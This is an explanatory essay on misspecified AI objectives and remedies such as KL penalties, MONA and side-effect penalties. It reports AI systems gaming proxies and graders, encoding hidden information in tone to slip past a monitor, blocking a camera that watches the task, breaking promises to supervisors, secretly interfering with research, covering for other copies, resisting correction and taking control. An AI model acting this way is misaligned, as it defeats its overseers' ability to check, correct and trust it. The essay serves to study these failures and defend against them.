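*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what happens to goals that an objective omits. In the model, people care about several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. The attributes draw on the same limited resources, and each has a minimum value. A designer gives a machine an objective that depends on only some of the attributes, and the machine optimises it as far as the resources allow.

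If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a scored attribute. That would raise its score, so the process would not have settled.

Their example is a recommender system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's wellbeing. The real value is the sum of the four. Attention is limited, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell score only revenue and engagement. Suppose that the designer also scores diversity and leaves out only wellbeing, the hardest to measure. The feed might then develop like this:

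| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Wellbeing | Score | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Early gains | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 7 | 12.4 | 19.4 |
| Best for people | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Best for the score | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 0 | 17.3 | 17.3 |

The score and the real value rise together at first. After the third row, the score keeps rising while the real value falls.

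A wider objective does help in this example. If no attribute can fall below zero, the final value is 10 with one attribute scored, 14.1 with two, 17.3 with three and 20 with all four. The possible harm from omitting an attribute depends on how far that attribute can fall. Suppose instead that each extra point of an attribute doubles the resources it needs, and that attributes can go below zero. Four attributes at 3 use 8 units each and have a total value of 12. Letting wellbeing fall to −10 frees almost 8 units, but these raise the other three attributes only to about 3.4 each, so the total value drops to about 0.2. If wellbeing falls to −100, the total is about −90, and the machine still chooses this outcome because its score is very slightly higher.

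The paper's main theorem generalises this. Optimising any incomplete objective eventually pushes the real value below any given level if two conditions hold. An omitted attribute's lowest possible value must be low enough, and a large enough change to the world in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable.

The theorem also assumes that the objective never changes, that the machine optimises it completely and that the goals compete. But goals do not always compete. For example, an agent scored on its long-run catch has to keep fish in the lake even if the fish stock is not part of its score. The *Meta Review* (2020) from NeurIPS, which published the paper, lists a similar concern about how well the results apply to current real-world settings.

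One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is for the machine to leave all unscored attributes as they are. With wellbeing held at 7, the machine in the example would stop at a value of 19.4. But it is hard to hold many attributes constant when nobody has fully listed them.

The designer could also revise the objective regularly, each time scoring the attributes for which an extra unit of resources would currently add the most value. This guarantees an improvement only if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly relative to how often the designer revises the objective. If the machine can be wasteful, switching it off immediately gives the best guarantee.

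Combining the remedies works best. At each review, the designer scores only two attributes, the one where resources add the most value and the one where they add the least, and the machine leaves the rest unchanged. In the example, the machine first trades wellbeing for revenue until both are 5, then diversity for engagement until both are 5, which gives the maximum of 20. However, the designer must be able to measure wellbeing, and the machine must let the designer change its objective.

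### Goals that the objective measures badly

Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, as with Facebook's comment counts. Overoptimisation is the stage at which a score keeps rising while what it is meant to measure gets worse, as in the last row of the table. Reward hacking is when an agent earns a high score through behaviour the designer didn't want.

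In an early systematic study, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested nine flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and insulin treatment, and in an Atari game. They trained agents of different sizes on each flawed reward and judged them by a second reward, which they treated as the true one. Five of the nine led to a lower true reward, and in four of those cases behaviour changed suddenly as the agents became more capable.

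In one traffic simulation, the true goal was short journeys and the proxy was average speed. Smaller neural networks let cars merge onto a highway. Larger ones stopped the merging cars on the ramp so that the more numerous cars on the highway didn't have to slow down. For example, 20 cars might all travel at 25 metres per second if one of them merged. If that car stops and the other 19 speed up to 30, the average rises to 28.5, but the stopped car never arrives.

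Pan and colleagues distinguish rewards that give the right things the wrong weights, rewards that measure the wrong quantity, and rewards that cover too little of the system. For example, a reward that covers only highway speeds may push a city's congestion onto local streets. Wrong weights lowered the true reward in one of four cases, wrong quantities in three of four, and too narrow a scope in the only case tested.

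The pandemic case is less clear. The proxy included health and the economy but left out political cost. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because restrictions without visible infections may cause unrest, but someone who gave political cost less weight might call it good policy.

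Researchers choose which reward to treat as the "true" one. In the insulin simulation, Pan and colleagues treated health risk as the proxy and the patient's expected costs as the true goal. In a similar simulation, *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead treated health as the true goal and used a proxy that prioritized saving money on insulin.

### Staying close to familiar situations

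Pan and colleagues found reward hacking even when the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated. Laidlaw and colleagues explain how this can happen. They measure the correlation in the situations that an existing "base policy" encounters, such as ordinary human driving. People almost never stop on a ramp forever, so data from their driving doesn't show that average speed is a bad measure there. An agent that optimises average speed finds those situations. Laidlaw and colleagues call it reward hacking when the optimised agent does worse than the base policy on the true reward.

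Their remedy is to penalise the agent for moving away from familiar situations:

score = proxy reward − λ × √(distance from the base policy).

The distance compares how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action there. The required penalty, λ, is proportional to √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation. This factor is 0.87 when r is 0.5 and 0.14 when r is 0.99, so a more closely correlated proxy needs a smaller penalty.

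Chatbot developers already penalise a model for drifting from its original version, and they measure drift by comparing the probabilities of the two versions' actions. In longer tasks, small changes in actions can add up. An agent that gives slightly less insulin each time, for example, may look much like the base policy until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range. The table shows the true reward in each case (higher is better), with traffic and insulin scores in thousands.

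| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Penalty on actions | Penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same as on actions | – |

With the penalty on situations and actions, agents achieved about 85 per cent of the possible improvement over the base policy in traffic and insulin treatment, but only 11 per cent in the pandemic. These figures use whichever penalty strength gave the best true reward. A designer who can't measure the true reward would have to guess that strength. The method also depends on a decent base policy. If the base policy is the current behaviour of a fishing fleet that overfishes, staying close to it preserves the overfishing.

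### Do more metrics help?

Adding a metric can help if it directly measures something the agent was sacrificing. But every new metric needs a weight and has its own flaws. Laidlaw and colleagues say that constraints likewise only shift the difficulty from designing a reward to choosing the constraints and weights. An extra signal can also do harm, as user ratings apparently did in the GPT-4o update. Even an accurate metric can be gamed, as taxable income was in the AI Economist.

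The most useful additions are therefore quantities that the agent can't easily fake. A count of the fish left in a lake is better than the agent's report that it fished responsibly, especially if someone other than the agent does the counting.

### Models that pursue the score

Even a complete and accurate objective might not become the agent's goal. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives one reason. Training strengthens whatever patterns of thought lead to high scores. A model that aims to do what its designers intended scores well as long as the grader, the process that scores its answers, rewards that. But when the grader makes mistakes, a model that aims for a high score can do better. A high score is also a simple goal that applies to every task.

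Redwood calls models that seek whatever gets them selected "fitness-seekers". Some might want reward for the current task, and some only for the current action. Others might want to be the model that the developer deploys, even if this means giving up reward. Redwood distinguishes them from schemers, which want to be selected because selection would help them achieve a further, long-term goal.

A system-level score does not solve this problem. A reward-seeking model scored on the health of a lake will protect the lake only to the extent that it expects someone to check. If it learns that the grader uses only a sensor by the jetty, it has a reason to protect the water there but not the rest of the lake.

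The best direct evidence comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026). Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI leaders who want honesty, while the other's described the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

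The researchers did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during its reinforcement learning. With a late version, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing the task broke its promise 87 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty. With an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The late version's honesty therefore depended much more on what it thought would earn a reward. On a set of coding tasks, the model's preference for the grader over other authorities also grew during training, while its preferences among the other authorities changed little.

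Højmark and colleagues also applied the test to a model trained in reward hacking. Its behaviour shifted by 86 percentage points depending on its beliefs about the grader, compared with 33 points for the original model.

The o3 versions came from a training run without safety training, so they were not the model that OpenAI released. The size of the effect also varied by task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, cites signs of related behaviour in newer models. A monitor that reads Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, though such awareness does not necessarily mean that the model was acting to satisfy the grader.

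One reply is that a model can earn high rewards without a concept of reward. It may just have a set of habits that happen to score well, such as always running the tests before handing in code. Redwood accepts that this is possible and that real motives will probably be mixed. A model that partly seeks reward and partly wants to help might behave better when it thinks nobody is scoring it.

Developers can also try to limit how much cheating harms a model's motives. In inoculation prompting, they tell the model during training that it may exploit the grader. Exploiting it then counts as following instructions, so the model can score well without learning to disobey. Redwood Research considers this promising but not certain to work perfectly.

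Another hope is that a good character, once trained in, will survive later rewards for bad behaviour. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested this in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, using gpt-oss-20b, a small model with public weights. They trained versions of the model to follow a written constitution that included a rule against gaming evaluations. They then trained both these versions and the original model with reinforcement learning on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. On a set of coding problems with contradictory tests, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3 to 38 per cent, and the models with the constitution learned to cheat too. Continuing to reward them for following the constitution did not reduce the cheating. The models with the constitution still cheated less than the original model on simple writing tasks, which were unlike the training tasks, so character training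 seems to have limited how far the habit spread.

### Why a wide, long-run goal can be dangerous

Suppose now that an agent really does adopt a wide, long-run goal. It works in a system with 200 parties, counting itself, and can spend 10 units of effort on taking control of the system. It expects this to raise every party's reward by 0.1 at each later step. The discounted value of taking control is then:

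| Whose reward counts | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | 0.9 | 9.9 |
| All 200 parties' | 180 | 1,980 |

A selfish agent would not spend the 10 units at either discount factor, but an agent that counts everyone would spend them at both. The kind of reasoning that led patient, altruistic agents to leave fish in the lake now favours taking control.

It also favours resisting correction. If people want to give the agent a new objective, and the agent expects the change to lower everyone's reward by 0.1 per step by its current measure, it stands to lose the same amounts. This is a serious problem because objectives are usually incomplete, and revising them is one of the remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose. A designer could make the objective include people's ability to correct the agent, but would then have to measure that ability as well.

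The calculation shows an incentive, but it doesn't establish what a trained model will do. There is some evidence of models acting on their own judgement against the people they work for. Anthropic has reported cases in which models secretly interfered with AI research they objected to. These cases don't show that a wide training objective caused the behaviour.

Narrow goals can limit the danger even when they are the wrong goals. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that a model that wants only reward for its current task is safer than a schemer in several ways. People can satisfy it easily. It has little time to take over anything, and little reason to hide its motives for years. If one copy monitors another, it has no direct reason to cover up the other's misbehaviour, because it cares only about its own reward.

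A team reward weakens that last protection, because when many copies of an agent share one score, each may gain by covering for the others. This problem doesn't appear in experiments with fish or wildfires, where no agent has to report on another.

Redwood Research doesn't consider reward-seeking models safe. These models may do work that looks good only where someone can check it, which is a particular problem for safety research. Their goals could change during use, and other actors could offer them rewards for helping to seize power. A sufficiently capable model might also take control to make its reward as secure as possible.

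### Short horizons with a far-sighted overseer

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to keep an agent's own horizon short without making its behaviour short-sighted. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary training gives an action credit for all the rewards that follow it. MONA instead trains each action on

immediate reward + the overseer's approval,

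where approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. In effect, the agent has a discount factor of zero, and any planning for later steps comes from the overseer.

An ordinary agent can gain by influencing any later situation or reward. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence only its current situation, its immediate reward and the overseer's approval. Training therefore gives it no incentive to set up a trick that pays off later, even one the overseer would never detect.

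Experiments compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Its reward depended on whether the tests were correct and whether the code passed, but not on whether the tests covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass. Its measured score was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA model had a lower measured score but wrote better code.

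In another setting, a language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan using only its rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's finances did so only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model hid the applicant's nationality in its tone. It described the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, then based its decision on that tone. The MONA model scored about as well as a model can without using nationality.

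The last setting was a simple grid in which an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. With a long enough horizon, the agent learned to block the camera with one box and push both into the hole. An agent trained with MONA pushed in one box, as intended. When the researchers made the overseer's estimates less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task, but at some horizons it still did so without blocking the camera.

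Approval has to be based on judgement rather than results. In the loan task, the researchers also tried basing approval on the outcome when a fixed copy of the model finished the job. The problem returned when the model learned to pass nationality to that copy through its tone.

Feedback after the outcome helped in the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, where the chatbots could not change the products. That difference may explain why their finding seems to conflict with this result. Feedback on outcomes is safest when the agent can't influence how people measure the outcome, and MONA is more useful when it can.

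### The costs of MONA

MONA doesn't prevent tricks that take only one step, such as flattering a user or hard-coding the expected answers. It also gives the agent a reason to make its actions look better to the overseer than they are. Designers have to make each step short enough that the overseer can judge it and that it can't do unacceptable damage on its own, which may be difficult with very capable agents.

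It also prevents agents from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved the move.

For these reasons, they did not recommend MONA for the AI systems of January 2025, which they thought could do only limited harm. They advised better monitoring instead, but warned against using a weak monitor's output as a reward in ordinary training. They compared this to treating an infection with weak antibiotics, because the misbehaviour that survives is the kind the monitor can't detect. The evidence for MONA is also limited, since both language-model experiments had only two steps.

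### Narrow agents in a shared lake

The obvious objection to narrow agents is that they can ruin whatever they share. Selfish fishing agents emptied the lake without seeking power or deceiving anyone. An agent that optimizes only its own catch this month will also empty the lake under MONA if the overseer judges its actions only by that agent's catch.

The overseer can count everyone's catch instead. A MONA agent gets 1 point for each ton it catches. In the earlier calculation, a ton left in the lake was worth 1.8 tons to the group at γ = 0.9. If the overseer gives the agent 1.8 points for each ton it leaves, the agent leaves the fish, even though it places no value on next month. The overseer supplies the wide scope and the long horizon, and the agent gains nothing by securing control over later months.

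A narrow objective is therefore safer mainly when somebody else, such as an overseer, a planner or a government that enforces catch limits, looks after the whole system. It is also most useful for agents capable enough to tamper with their scores or resist correction. If nobody looks after the lake and the agents are too weak to do either, a wider objective is better.

### Between narrow and wide

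Several compromises make an agent's objective take some account of the wider system without having the agent maximise a system-level score. One is to set target ranges, because an agent has less to gain from unlimited resources once every quantity is within its range. Developers can also break a large job into small tasks. For example, Redwood Research suggests giving an agent a limited research question and part of a budget instead of telling it to advance AI as a whole, though agents with separate tasks will cooperate less well.

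A side-effect penalty lets the agent pursue a narrow task but charges it for changing anything else:

score = task reward − λ × (change compared with a baseline).

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein to penalize an agent for making the world differ from how it would have been if the agent had never existed. For example, if a single agent takes 50 tons of fish from a full lake of 100 tons, the lake is back at 100 by the end of the month and the penalty is zero. If it takes 60, the lake ends the month at 80 and the penalty is for a change of 20.

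This penalty is similar to the difference reward, except that it penalizes every change, even a good one such as restocking a dead lake. It also fails to protect a lake that others are already emptying, because one more overfishing agent then makes no difference to the final stock.

Laidlaw and colleagues mention another alternative, the quantiliser. The agent picks at random from, say, the best tenth of the actions that a base policy would take, instead of taking the best action it can find. Any given disaster is then at most ten times as likely as it is under the base policy. This works well if disasters are very rare under the base policy, but not if the base policy overfishes every month.

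Developers can add long-term results to what they reward. Redwood Research thinks this could make reward-seeking models more useful, but advises against making such results the main incentive. Models that seek later rewards are easier for outsiders to influence with promises, and gaming a long-term measure could do more damage than gaming a short-term one.

The remaining option is to train on a narrow objective and use wide metrics only to evaluate the result. An agent that was never rewarded on a metric has had less chance to learn to game it, so a large gap between the training score and the wide metric is a warning sign. Redwood Research recommends keeping some high-quality checks out of training to preserve this signal. But a model that seeks reward may also behave well when it recognises a test.

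Developers can make a metric less reliable without training on it, by using it to choose which models to keep. Suppose 99 per cent of training runs produce a bad model, and a check catches nine out of ten bad models and passes every good one. Of 1,000 models, 990 are bad and 99 of those pass, along with all 10 good ones. A developer who retrains until a model passes will keep a bad one about 91 per cent of the time. Repeated failures are a reason to change how the models are trained, but Redwood warns that a company in a race may be tempted to keep trying until one passes.
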